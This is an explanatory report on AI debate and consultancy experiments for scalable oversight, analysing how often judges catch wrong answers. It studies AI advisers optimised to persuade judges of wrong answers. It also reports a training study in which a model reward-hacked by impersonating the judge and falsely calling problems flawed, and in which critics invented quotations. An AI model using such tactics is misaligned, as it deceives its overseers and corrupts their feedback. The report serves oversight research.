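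The transcripts help explain this. One program counted sentences that begin with "I", and the consultant had to claim that "Hello world" contained one. It resorted to talk of metaphor and abstract logic, and the judge did not believe it. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if the prompt mentioned misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the honest advisers then made more mistakes.

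The researchers dropped the project in that form. In their postmortem, they conclude that the high consultancy scores made the setting invalid and were not evidence against debate, because the experiment needed an AI that could deceive people. This is reasonable for a study of future, more deceptive systems. But if researchers keep only the settings in which consultants deceive judges well, they select for a low W, and debate will tend to look good at a 50% error rate. The results would apply to deceptive advisers but would not show much about how often real advisers deceive people.

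### Should the adviser be wrong half the time?

In his later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael again presents consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. A consultant that is wrong half the time fits that role if raters find true and false answers equally convincing, because training then rewards both equally.

But the error rate could be higher than one half. On a question where the false answer is easier to defend, a model that optimizes only for winning would choose the false answer every time. If every question were like that, s would be 100%, and the human results would give 60% for consultancy against 84% for debate. If the truth is usually easier to defend, the same model will mostly give the true answer.

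In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) builds on this second possibility and argues that researchers should let the consultant choose its side. Random assignment discards any information the model has about the answer, so a protocol that beats assigned consultancy may still be worse than simpler ways of using the model.

Julian Michael replied in the comments that the group never meant people to use assigned consultancy in practice. They wanted to measure how much useful information each protocol gives a judge. If a consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always deferring to it, but a judge in an assigned debate could not rely on deference in this way. The scores would then reflect the consultant's knowledge as well as the quality of supervision, leaving less room for a better protocol to show an improvement. Michael thought the fair comparison for a consultant who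 chooses its side was a debate in which the AI also chooses.

Roger accepted this for researchers who want to find out how to make debate work, but still wanted the strongest alternative as the baseline for those who want the best way to get answers from an untrusted AI. So the two mostly disagreed about which question an experiment should answer. The even split suits a test of whether an opponent helps the judge recognize a lie, but it is a poor guide to whether debate would improve on a model that is usually right, because it lowers the score for deference from 90% to 50%.

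Elasky and colleagues add that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it doesn't believe. This objection fits the human consultants better than the AI ones, since the humans could defend a wrong answer well. In the 2023 AI results, forcing GPT-4 to defend wrong answers made them more common, but it also seems to have made them easy to catch, and AI consultancy scored higher when there were more of them.

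The statistical case for the even split is strong in a study this small. If only 10% of the 96 human consultancies had been dishonest, W would have come from about ten cases, and its margin of error would have grown from 14 points to about 30. This justifies collecting as many wrong cases as right ones, but not giving them equal weight in the final score. Researchers can publish R and W separately and let readers choose the weights. Zhang and colleagues at least state the condition when they cite the finding, writing that judges do worse under consultancy when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time.

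The judges started each case assuming that the AI was as likely to be wrong as right, and they learned to treat thin evidence as a sign of deception. This habit led them to the wrong answer in about a quarter of the consultancies where the AI was honest. People who knew that the AI was usually right would probably drop the habit, but Recchia and colleagues point out that random assignment does not test the opposite danger, that such people will trust the AI too much to notice when it is wrong.

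## Advisers optimised to persuade: Khan and colleagues, 2024, and later training studies

In the New York University experiment, GPT-4 defended wrong answers so clumsily that judges caught it 87% of the time. Khan and colleagues kept the story questions and the even split between right and wrong answers but made their AI advisers as persuasive as they could, which made the wrong answers harder to catch.

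### Picking the most persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues kept only QuALITY questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but that fewer than half of readers got right after 45 seconds with the story. Judges again chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

This selection affects W. A tempting wrong answer has some support in the story, so a dishonest adviser can quote evidence for it. On other question sets, such as MMLU, models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, which revealed the right answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues warn that if a model always concedes when assigned the wrong answer, judges score 100% even though the protocol is useless.

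Khan and colleagues used a method called best-of-N to make the advisers more persuasive without training them. At each turn the adviser, usually GPT-4 Turbo, wrote up to 32 versions of its argument (16 in the main experiments). A second copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which like the judge had not read the story, estimated how likely each version was to win over the judge, and only the top-rated version went into the transcript. In an alternative method, a critic model wrote several critiques of a draft, and the adviser revised the draft in response to the most helpful one. Best-of-N produced the more persuasive advisers. Neither method used the correct answers, so both rewarded whatever convinced the judge.

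Each session lasted three rounds. The consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so judges read the same amount in both formats. In the interactive version, a human judge asked questions between rounds. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript, in which GPT-4 Turbo had questioned the consultant.

| Judge | No advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
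| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People did equally well in static and interactive debates, so asking their own questions did not help them.

### Which consultants fooled people

A person can't judge the same question twice without remembering it, so the platform chose at random, with equal odds, whether the consultant in each human consultancy would be honest or dishonest. Khan and colleagues didn't give every judge equal numbers of each, because a judge who had agreed with the first several consultants could then infer that the next ones were probably lying. Some judges therefore saw more honest consultants than others. To correct for this, the researchers calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, then averaged the two. For example, a judge who was 95% accurate with honest consultants (R) and 60% accurate with dishonest ones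 (W), and who got 30 honest consultants and 20 dishonest ones, would have a raw score of 81% but an adjusted score of 77.5%.

Khan and colleagues plot R and W for human judges without stating the values, but they also read the transcript for every wrong judgement and labelled its causes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which can happen only in a model-wrong case. In 13%, the consultant defending the correct answer chose poor quotations, which can happen only in a model-right case. So between 74% and 87% of the mistakes in consultancy came from dishonest consultants.

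Out of 100 consultancies, half honest and half dishonest, judges made 22 mistakes, of which between 16 and 19 would be on the dishonest half. This puts W between 62% and 67%, and R between 89% and 94%.

These figures are close to those for the human consultants at New York University (R = 88%, W = 60%) and far from those for GPT-4 in the same study (R = 74%, W = 87%). All three sets of consultants were wrong about half the time. The optimized AI consultant was about as hard to catch in a wrong answer as a skilled person. The judges and models also differed, so the change from GPT-4's figures can't all be attributed to optimization.

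### What optimization did to AI judges

With AI judges, Khan and colleagues varied the consultant's strength. Consultants became more persuasive as the number of candidate arguments grew, but those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and overall accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

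They show this trend in graphs, but a small replication gives counts for unoptimized consultants. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran their code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and only one version of each argument. The judge was right 39 times with an honest consultant and 13 times with a dishonest one, so R is 97.5% and W is 32.5%. These average 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%, apparently by mistake. The judge did better by believing an honest consultant than by reading the story itself, which gave 34 right answers, but it also believed the dishonest consultant on 27 of the 40 questions.

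In the original study, with 16 versions to choose from, R and W add up to 108 points, so W is at least 8%. Fleming's judge accepted the consultant's answer in 66 of 80 cases, or 82.5%. If optimisation did not make the consultant less convincing overall, the judge accepted optimised consultants at least that often, and R must exceed W by at least 65 points. This puts R at 87% or more and W at 22% or less.

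W therefore seems to have fallen from about 33% to between 8% and 22%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different samples of questions and Fleming's W has a margin of error of about 15 points.

In debate, optimisation had the opposite effect and raised judge accuracy. Debaters on both sides became more persuasive, but those defending the correct answer improved more. Judge accuracy in Fleming's unoptimised debates was 83%, compared with 76% in the original study, but with only 40 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

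### Ten and twenty-five per cent wrong

The ranges for R and W are narrow enough to show how debate's lead changes when the consultant is wrong less often.

| Share of wrong answers | Always defer | People, consultancy | People, debate | AI judge, consultancy | AI judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 86–91% | 88% | 80–91% | 76% |
| 25% | 75% | 83–86% | 88% | 70–77% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 78% | 88% | 54% | 76% |

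With human judges, debate's ten-point lead over consultancy shrinks to between two and five points when 25% of the answers are wrong, and either protocol could be ahead when 10% are wrong. With AI judges, debate's 22-point lead falls to somewhere between a six-point lead and a one-point deficit at 25%, and consultancy leads by at least four points at 10%.

The AI judge's success when 10% of the answers are wrong isn't evidence of oversight, however, because it comes from accepting nearly every answer. Debate beats always deferring only when the share of wrong answers exceeds 24% with an AI judge, or 12% with a human judge.

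The table is based on the assumption that the rarer wrong answers would be as persuasive as those in the experiment, where an adviser received a plausible wrong answer and chose the best of 16 arguments for it. A model that is wrong by accident a tenth of the time might be easier to catch, or harder if it has learned from its judges what they find convincing.

### Training debaters by self-play

Best-of-N only selects among arguments that a model can already produce. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) changed the model itself. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate debate transcripts from the two earlier studies. The model then debated copies of itself. It wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, a judge model estimated each speech's probability of winning, and training made the model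 more likely to write the speech with the higher probability. The consultants trained the same way, but without an opponent.

The judge needed training as well. An ordinary GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultants had learned to persuade it. If half the consultants were wrong, R was 44 points higher than W. Arnesen and colleagues made the judge tougher by training GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts from the earlier experiments until its confidence suited a consultant who is right half the time. This makes consultancy a fairer comparison, but the judge suits only that share of wrong answers and would probably be too suspicious of an adviser who is right nine times in ten.

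Debate training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. Consultancy training made consultants better at convincing judges but produced no such gain in accuracy. The debaters were trained without seeing which answers were correct, so the result supports the hope that rewarding persuasion can favour the truth when an opponent argues back.

### Hearing both sides without a debate

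In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and the advisers can attack each other's case. Arnesen and colleagues tested three forms of consultancy to separate the effects of these two differences.

Single consultancy is the ordinary version. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the resulting probabilities. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and gives one verdict. The consultants never see each other's arguments, so they can't refute them.

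Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 90% after hearing from an honest consultant and 30% after hearing from a dishonest one. In single consultancy, the judge is right if the coin flip assigns the honest consultant and wrong otherwise. In the ensembled version, the two probabilities average 60%, so the judge is right every time. More generally, if the judge gives the correct answer probability p after the honest case and q after the dishonest one, the ensemble is right whenever p + q is above 100%.

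Each question now has one outcome, whichever side a single consultant would have been randomly assigned, so accuracy no longer depends on s. Averaging also cancels any tendency to trust whoever is speaking, because it helps both answers equally. Like assigned debate, both versions give a horizontal line on the graph of accuracy against the share of wrong answers.

Double consultancy was the strongest of the three and closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage over a lone consultant therefore seems to come from the judge hearing both sides, and a smaller part from the exchange between them. But judge accuracy in double consultancy did not rise with the consultants' skill, so the opportunity to refute may matter more as advisers improve. The consultants had trained to win alone, however, so the test doesn't show what consultants trained for double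 consultancy would do.

Both versions also discard the information that Roger wanted to keep, because they hide which answer the AI would have given by itself.

### Training on a judge's approval

In these experiments, researchers gave the adviser an answer and varied how well it argued. Ordinary training lets the model choose its answer and rewards it if the judge approves. The average reward is then the share of answers that the judge accepts:

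approval = (1 − s)R + s(1 − W).

A model can raise its approval rate by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes more convincing. Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers (R) and rejects 60% of wrong ones (W). If the model is wrong 30% of the time, the judge approves 75% of its answers. Cutting the error rate to 20% would raise approval to 80%. Keeping the error rate at 30% but making the wrong answers convincing enough to lower W to 43% would have the same effect.

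This can happen with human raters. Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate them. In this report's notation, false acceptance rises and W falls. Arnesen and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to worry about consultancy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed the process with an AI judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the judge to earn reward without doing the task well. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, a second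 copy of the model first criticised the solution and earned reward when the judge rejected it.

In the baseline, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to whether the answers were right. Together, these results mean that W was falling.

Kenton and colleagues measured the relation with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect judge. If R, W and s are fractions and a is the share of answers that the judge accepts, it equals

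(R + W − 1) × √[s(1 − s) / (a(1 − a))].

It therefore also depends on the share of wrong answers, but only slightly unless errors are rare. A judge with R = 95% and W = 60% gets 0.61 whether 25% or 40% of the answers are wrong, but 0.45 when only 5% are wrong. So a rising error rate is unlikely to explain much of the decline in the baseline.

### The errors that survive

The baseline model made different kinds of mistakes as training went on. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a reviewer, to write with false authority and to declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained some impersonation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. W measured on the model's early mistakes would be a poor guide to how often the judge caught the later ones.

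The earlier invented example of slips and subtle errors assumed that a better model stops making the mistakes a judge can easily catch. Training on approval selects for this change, because it penalizes a mistake only if the judge notices it. Kenton and colleagues also found that success at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a model can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many questions.

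With a critic present, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and these errors included shortcuts and an occasional claim that the problem was flawed, but not the impersonation. Debate training used a lower learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking.

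Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. At first it obeyed, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The deliberate errors largely disappeared, leaving the mistakes it made unintentionally. How well a judge catches deliberate errors may therefore not reliably predict how well it catches the errors that remain after training.

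### Critics who attack right answers

A critic can fool the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote very long critiques and won on almost every problem. A judge who rejects every answer has W = 100% and R = 0, so the judge's accuracy is just the share of the solver's answers that are wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length, but also left it less room to explain a subtle error.

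Even with the limits, the critic's behaviour changed during training. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did. Later it rarely conceded, and it mixed genuine objections with quibbles about the problem's wording. With a weaker judge that could not reason at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

The reason is the critic's reward. Suppose 10% of solutions are wrong. A critic who gets all of those rejected and admits that the rest are correct earns 0.10 on average. If it also gets half of the correct solutions rejected, it earns 0.55. If 50% of solutions are wrong, the figures are 0.50 and 0.75. So as the solver improves, the critic can gain more by attacking correct solutions, which puts more pressure on R.

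Wells and colleagues (2026) had this problem in a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with theirs. They trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, most of which it could already solve. The critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. The low share of wrong solutions may have contributed, although Kenton and colleagues also had to restrain their critic on much harder problems.

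The solver in that experiment still became more accurate. A judge who is harsh on every solution can teach the solver something, as long as correct solutions do a little better than wrong ones. The judge's verdicts became less reliable while the answers improved, so judge accuracy alone would have made this training look like a failure.

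## Letting the AI choose its side: Google DeepMind, 2024

The solver in those training runs chose its own answer and earned reward when the judge approved. Fabien Roger had argued for a similar arrangement in *Open consultancy* in March 2024, as a way to get true answers from an AI that knows more than its users and may be working against them. That July, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a version without the training. Their results show how debate and consultancy compare when the AI's only wrong answers are its own mistakes.

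### A consultant trained to convince

Roger's consultant picks one of two answers and writes a justification. A judge who knows less estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and that estimate is the consultant's reward. If the best argument for the true answer gets an estimate of 80% and the best argument for the false one gets 60%, even a deceptive consultant gets a higher reward by choosing the true answer. The method therefore works only where the truth is easier to argue for.

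After training, users ask the consultant to pick an answer and accept it without involving the judge. The score is then 1 − s, the deference baseline, and the judge affects it only through what the consultant learned in training. Unlike OpenTrust, this scheme gives the AI a reason to choose the correct answer.

Roger expects this scheme to beat debate when judges are erratic. In a hypothetical example, persuasiveness scores average 51 for true arguments and 49 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. The true side then wins only about 56% of debates. A consultant that can't predict the variation does best by always picking the true side, so all of its answers are correct. Training can teach it to do this even if judges favor the truth only slightly, because training averages over many questions.

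The judge must ignore the fact that the consultant chose its side. A judge who had learned that the consultant was nearly always right would give every answer full marks, so the consultant would earn the same reward for lying. Roger therefore recommends training the judge on randomly assigned answers, half of them wrong. The even split still helps keep the judge suspicious, although it no longer matches how often the consultant is wrong.

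One commenter objected that non-experts may find true and false arguments equally convincing if they hear only one side. A skilled consultant could persuade them either that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, whereas in a debate they would have to choose between the two arguments. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, but thought only experiments could show when this begins to matter. He gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY, the set of story questions used in the earlier experiments.

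### Nine tasks, four judges

Kenton and colleagues did not test that prediction, because their 2024 study involved no training. They used nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the consultant and the debaters. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

Three tasks were extractive: the advisers could read a text that the judge could not see. One was QuALITY, another used questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third was a version of the hard science test GPQA in which the advisers read an expert's explanation of the answer. Five were closed, so the advisers and the judge had the same information: MMLU, GPQA without the explanations, grade-school mathematics, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The last task was multimodal, with college-level questions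 about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge on that task because only it could process images.

In the assigned version, the researchers ran two consultancies on every question, one for each answer, so exactly half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Khan and colleagues had earlier shown this for AI judges, but only on QuALITY. Carro and colleagues later found no advantage for debate over consultancy with AI judges.

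The comparison with a judge who had no adviser was less favourable.

| Judge | Debate against no advice, extractive tasks | Debate against no advice, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the extractive tasks, every judge did even better when it could read the text itself. On the image questions, debate did not differ significantly from no advice, while assigned consultancy was significantly worse than no advice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate when half of its answers are wrong. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on closed tasks, since Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 has as much knowledge as the debaters.

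The researchers also read 24 closed-task debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 on logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

### How filtering produced the open results

Kenton and colleagues reused their existing consultancies instead of running new sessions in which the AI chose its side. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then kept only the consultancy in which it had defended the answer it gave. This lowered s from 50% to the model's own error rate, which was 12% on extractive questions, 16% on closed questions and 29% on questions with images.

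For open debate, Google DeepMind reused the existing debates and only marked one side of each as the protagonist. The verdicts stayed the same, so open debate has the same overall accuracy as assigned debate. Any change in the ranking therefore comes from a change in consultancy's accuracy.

Filtering requires few resources and compares both protocols on the same questions. But the judges saw the same transcripts as in the assigned version, so their verdicts can't reflect knowledge that the adviser had chosen its answer or was usually right. The consultants were also told to convince the judges, so they may have hidden doubts that a model answering freely would have expressed.

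The deference baseline helped reveal a mistake in the first release. Roger noticed that weak judges in open consultancy scored lower than they would have by trusting the consultant. In response, the researchers checked their code and found that they had selected transcripts by the judge's answer instead of the consultant's. Kenton and colleagues corrected the plots on 11 July 2024. The correction mainly raised the reported accuracy of open consultancy, so that the weak judges' scores roughly matched the consultant's accuracy.

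### Equal totals, different mistakes

In the corrected results, open consultancy beat open debate on extractive tasks, and on closed tasks with the weaker judges. The two protocols were about equal on closed tasks with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, and on the image questions.

Judges made very different mistakes in the two formats, which these totals don't show. When the AI's own answer was right, judges did slightly better in consultancy. When it was wrong, they did much better in debate, where an opponent argued for the correct answer.

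Kenton and colleagues show R and W as bars without printed values, but the ranking of the totals limits how large debate's gain in W can be relative to its loss in R. Debate gains (1 − s*)/s* points of W for each point of R it loses, where s* is the crossover share. If consultancy is ahead at the measured s, then s* must be higher than s, so debate gains fewer than (1 − s)/s points of W for each point of R it loses.

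| Tasks and judge | Share of wrong answers | Higher total | Crossover share | Points of W that debate gained per point of R lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 12% | Consultancy | Above 12% | Less than 7.3 |
| Closed, weaker judges | 16% | Consultancy | Above 16% | Less than 5.3 |
| Closed, Gemini Pro 1.5 | 16% | About equal | Near 16% | About 5 |
| Images, Gemini Pro 1.5 | 29% | About equal | Near 29% | About 2.4 |

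At a 12% error rate, each percentage point of R affects more than seven times as many questions as a point of W. Debate could therefore catch several percentage points more of the wrong answers for each point it lost on right ones and still score lower overall.

The researchers also report how often the judge sided with the AI's chosen answer. With two possible answers, this approval rate and the accuracy together determine both R and W:

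R = (accuracy + approval − s) / [2(1 − s)]

W = (accuracy − approval + s) / (2s).

If two protocols have equal accuracy on the same questions, the one with the higher approval rate must have a higher R and a lower W. In an invented example with 16% wrong answers, both protocols score 84%, the same as a judge who accepts everything. The judge approves 96% of answers in consultancy and 86% in debate, so the formulas give R = 98% and W = 13% for consultancy, and R = 92% and W = 44% for debate. Out of 1,000 answers, the consultancy judge catches 20 errors and rejects 20 correct answers, while the debate judge catches 70 errors and rejects 70 correct answers.

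With the same figures, debate would lead by almost 13 points if half the answers were wrong, and consultancy would lead by about four points if only 5% were. Debate can therefore win clearly in the assigned version and at best tie in the open one, even if judges respond to the arguments the same way in both.

In open consultancy, weak judges are about as accurate as the consultant, so R and W can be roughly estimated. A judge that matches the consultant's accuracy must reject about as many right answers as it catches wrong ones. On closed tasks, an R of 95% would then imply a W of about 26%, and an R of 98% a W of about 11%. These estimates are sensitive to small differences in accuracy. If the judge's accuracy were two percentage points below the consultant's, the 26% would fall to 14%.

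Kenton and colleagues also report in summary that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Taken literally, this means the judge accepts both at the same rate. Such a judge can match the consultant's accuracy only by accepting every choice.

That would be useless for training, however good the total looks. Training depends on how much more often the judge approves a right answer than a wrong one, which is R + W − 100 points. In the invented example, this margin is 10 points in consultancy and 35 in debate. The margin does not depend on s, so debate could be better for training even where consultancy gives more accurate verdicts. But the margin compares right and wrong answers to different questions, while training depends on how the judge would treat both answers to the same question.

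Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their side, so that neither has to attack a correct answer. This might recover some of the lost R. *When does debate help a weak judge* describes a later test on code and logic in which the second AI is allowed to agree with the first.

### Why the AI's own errors are harder to catch

In consultancy, judges caught fewer errors when the AI consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned one. When the consultant was defending a right answer, whether it had chosen that answer or been assigned it made little difference.

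Kenton and colleagues attribute the gap to harder questions. Their debate results fit this explanation, because judges heard the case for both answers and were still less accurate when the protagonist was wrong. But a model may also argue better for the answer it would choose itself, which would produce the same pattern. Checking how well each judge answered the same questions without advice would help separate the two explanations.

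In one case, question difficulty alone could produce a large gap in W, even if the consultant never persuaded the judge. On closed tasks with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, the judge and the consultant are the same model with the same information. Suppose the judge ignores the consultant and repeats the answer it would give directly. When the consultant chooses its own answer, the judge catches none of its errors, because the judge gets those same questions wrong, so W is 0%. When researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer on every question, the judge is right 84% of the time, so W is 84%.

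The two sets of consultancies also overlap, because the open runs are a selection from the assigned ones. If W_own is the judge's accuracy on wrong answers the model would have given, and W_forced is its accuracy on those it would not have given, then

W_assigned = s × W_own + (1 − s) × W_forced.

The plotted difference between assigned and natural errors therefore slightly understates how much easier forced errors are to catch. On the image questions, it is only 71% of the gap between W_forced and W_own.

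The overlap also makes the similar results for right answers less informative. On extractive tasks, 88% of the assigned consultancies for the correct answer are the same runs that filtering kept. Even if judges were 20 points less accurate when the consultant had to defend a correct answer it would not have chosen, R would be only 2.4 points lower in the assigned set than in the filtered set.

### What happens when assigned errors stand in for real ones

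A researcher who has only assigned results might try to predict the open results by keeping R and W the same and lowering s. In a hypothetical case with s = 16%, judges are right on 90% of the correct answers the model believes and 80% of the correct answers it doesn't believe. They catch 30% of the wrong answers it believes and 70% of the wrong answers it is assigned but doesn't believe. The assigned experiment then measures R = 88% and W = 64%.

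| With 16% wrong answers | Predicted from assigned errors | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | 58 | 112 |

The prediction puts the judge just above the deference baseline of 84%, but the judge actually scores below it. Predicted accuracy is off by only four points, while the predicted number of accepted errors is off by almost half. A rough match between predicted and observed accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the forecast of false acceptance is right. For the judge that ignores its adviser, reweighting correctly predicts 84% accuracy, but it also predicts that the judge catches 84% of errors when it catches none.

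So we can't assume that W measured on assigned errors applies to a deployed model that chooses its own answers. A forecast needs W measured on the model's own mistakes, or at least on questions of similar difficulty. Even W from the filtered runs describes only Gemini Pro 1.5's mistakes on these tasks, and a better model would make different ones.

Some apparent mistakes may also come from faulty questions. When the researchers read 12 failed debates on TruthfulQA, they judged six of the questions to be naturally ambiguous. If a model is really wrong on 13 questions in 100 and disagrees with a doubtful answer key on three more, almost a fifth of its recorded errors are disputable. A judge who reasonably accepts those three answers loses points on W. When errors are assigned instead, the three doubtful questions make up only 3% of the wrong cases.

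### A few dozen mistakes

The study made about five million calls to language models, but its estimates of W depend on far fewer questions.

| Task type | Questions | Wrong answers by the AI | Margin of error on W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (three tasks) | 384 | About 46 | 14 points |
| Closed (five tasks) | 640 | About 102 | 10 points |
| Images (one task) | 128 | About 37 | 16 points |

These are 95% margins for a W near 50%, and they are somewhat smaller for a W near 0% or 100%. The researchers ran most questions twice with the order of the answers swapped, which reduces noise in the judge's verdicts but adds no new AI mistakes. A single extractive task has only about 15 wrong answers on average, which gives a margin of about 25 points. The finding that debate catches many more errors is more reliable than any single value of W because it comes from several judges and types of task,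 although the judges all saw the same few mistakes.

Pooling tasks gives smaller margins of error but mixes questions of very different difficulty. If the model got 45% of the GPQA questions wrong, that task would supply 58 of the 102 wrong answers on closed tasks. W would then mostly measure how judges handle hard science, while R would come largely from easier subjects. Assigned errors are spread equally over the five tasks, so part of the gap between assigned and natural errors could come from this difference in subject matter.

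## Evaluators told the model is usually right: Recchia and colleagues, 2025–2026

Kenton and colleagues lowered the share of wrong answers by filtering old transcripts, so their AI judges could not know that the adviser was usually right. In two experiments, Recchia and colleagues told human participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, without giving a figure. The model got exactly a quarter of each participant's questions wrong, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%.

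Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or the constructed language Lojban. Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know much about because they suspected that people in the 2022 sandwiching study had answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

### Questioning GPT-3.5

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, each answered four questions with GPT-3.5's help. The researchers had already asked GPT-3.5 every question directly, and they gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong.

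Participants first guessed alone, then questioned the chatbot for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes. The instructions included tips from the 2022 study, such as clearing the chatbot's memory and asking about each option separately. Before the chat, half the participants also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
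| People after the chat | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The chat helped people, but they would have done at least as well by accepting GPT-3.5's original answers. The group without the arguments scored significantly below the model (p = 0.003), while the group with them did not (p = 0.37). A direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference, so these results don't show that the arguments raised overall accuracy.

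Recchia and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 could copy a good questioner's methods. They showed it each participant's conversations and told it to use the same strategy on 72 new questions, where it normally scored 75%. Half the participants knew they would earn £6 if this raised the score by ten percentage points, but the incentive made no detectable difference to their accuracy. No participant's strategy reached the target. The best scored 84.9%, but that participant's conversations were unusually long, which seems to have helped mainly by giving the model more chances to reconsider.

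### Right and wrong cases in the first experiment

Each of the 192 participants had one question that GPT-3.5 had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, so W is 72/192, or 37.5%. Overall, participants answered 71% of questions correctly, or about 545 of 768. Subtracting the 72 leaves about 473 correct answers on the 576 questions that GPT-3.5 had got right, so R is about 82%.

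On the questions where GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with its help did worse than random guessing, which would have given a W of 50%. Some of the 120 failures may not have been false acceptances, though, because a participant who ended at exactly 50% also counted as incorrect.

With these figures, assisted people beat always accepting the model's answer only if the model is wrong on more than 18 / (18 + 37.5), or 32%, of the questions, give or take about six points. The model was wrong on 25% of the questions in the experiment, so the headline result was that assisted people did worse than the model alone. With the same R and W, people would have scored 60% against the model's 50% if the model had been wrong on 50% of the questions, and 78% against its 90% if it had been wrong on 10%.

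Participants who had read the arguments were more accurate on cases where the model was wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching drop in accuracy on cases where it was right. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis with the same p-value would be. But the result agrees with the Google DeepMind finding that AI judges catch more of a model's own errors when they are also given the opposing argument.

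The p-value gives a rough idea of the effect's size. With 96 people in each group, a standard comparison of two proportions reaches p < 0.001 only if the 72 successes split 47 to 25 or more unevenly. At 47 to 25, W would be 49% with the arguments and 26% without them. The group totals would then imply an R of about 81% with the arguments and 83% without.

| Share of wrong answers | Always defer | Chat only | Arguments and chat |
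|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 80% | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 78% |
| 25% | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 65% |

On these estimates, the arguments help evaluators when the model is wrong more than about 9% of the time. However, the two-point drop in R amounts to about seven answers out of 288 and could easily be chance, in which case there is no such threshold. The arguments also lower the share of wrong answers above which people do better than they would by deferring to the model, from 39% to 28%.

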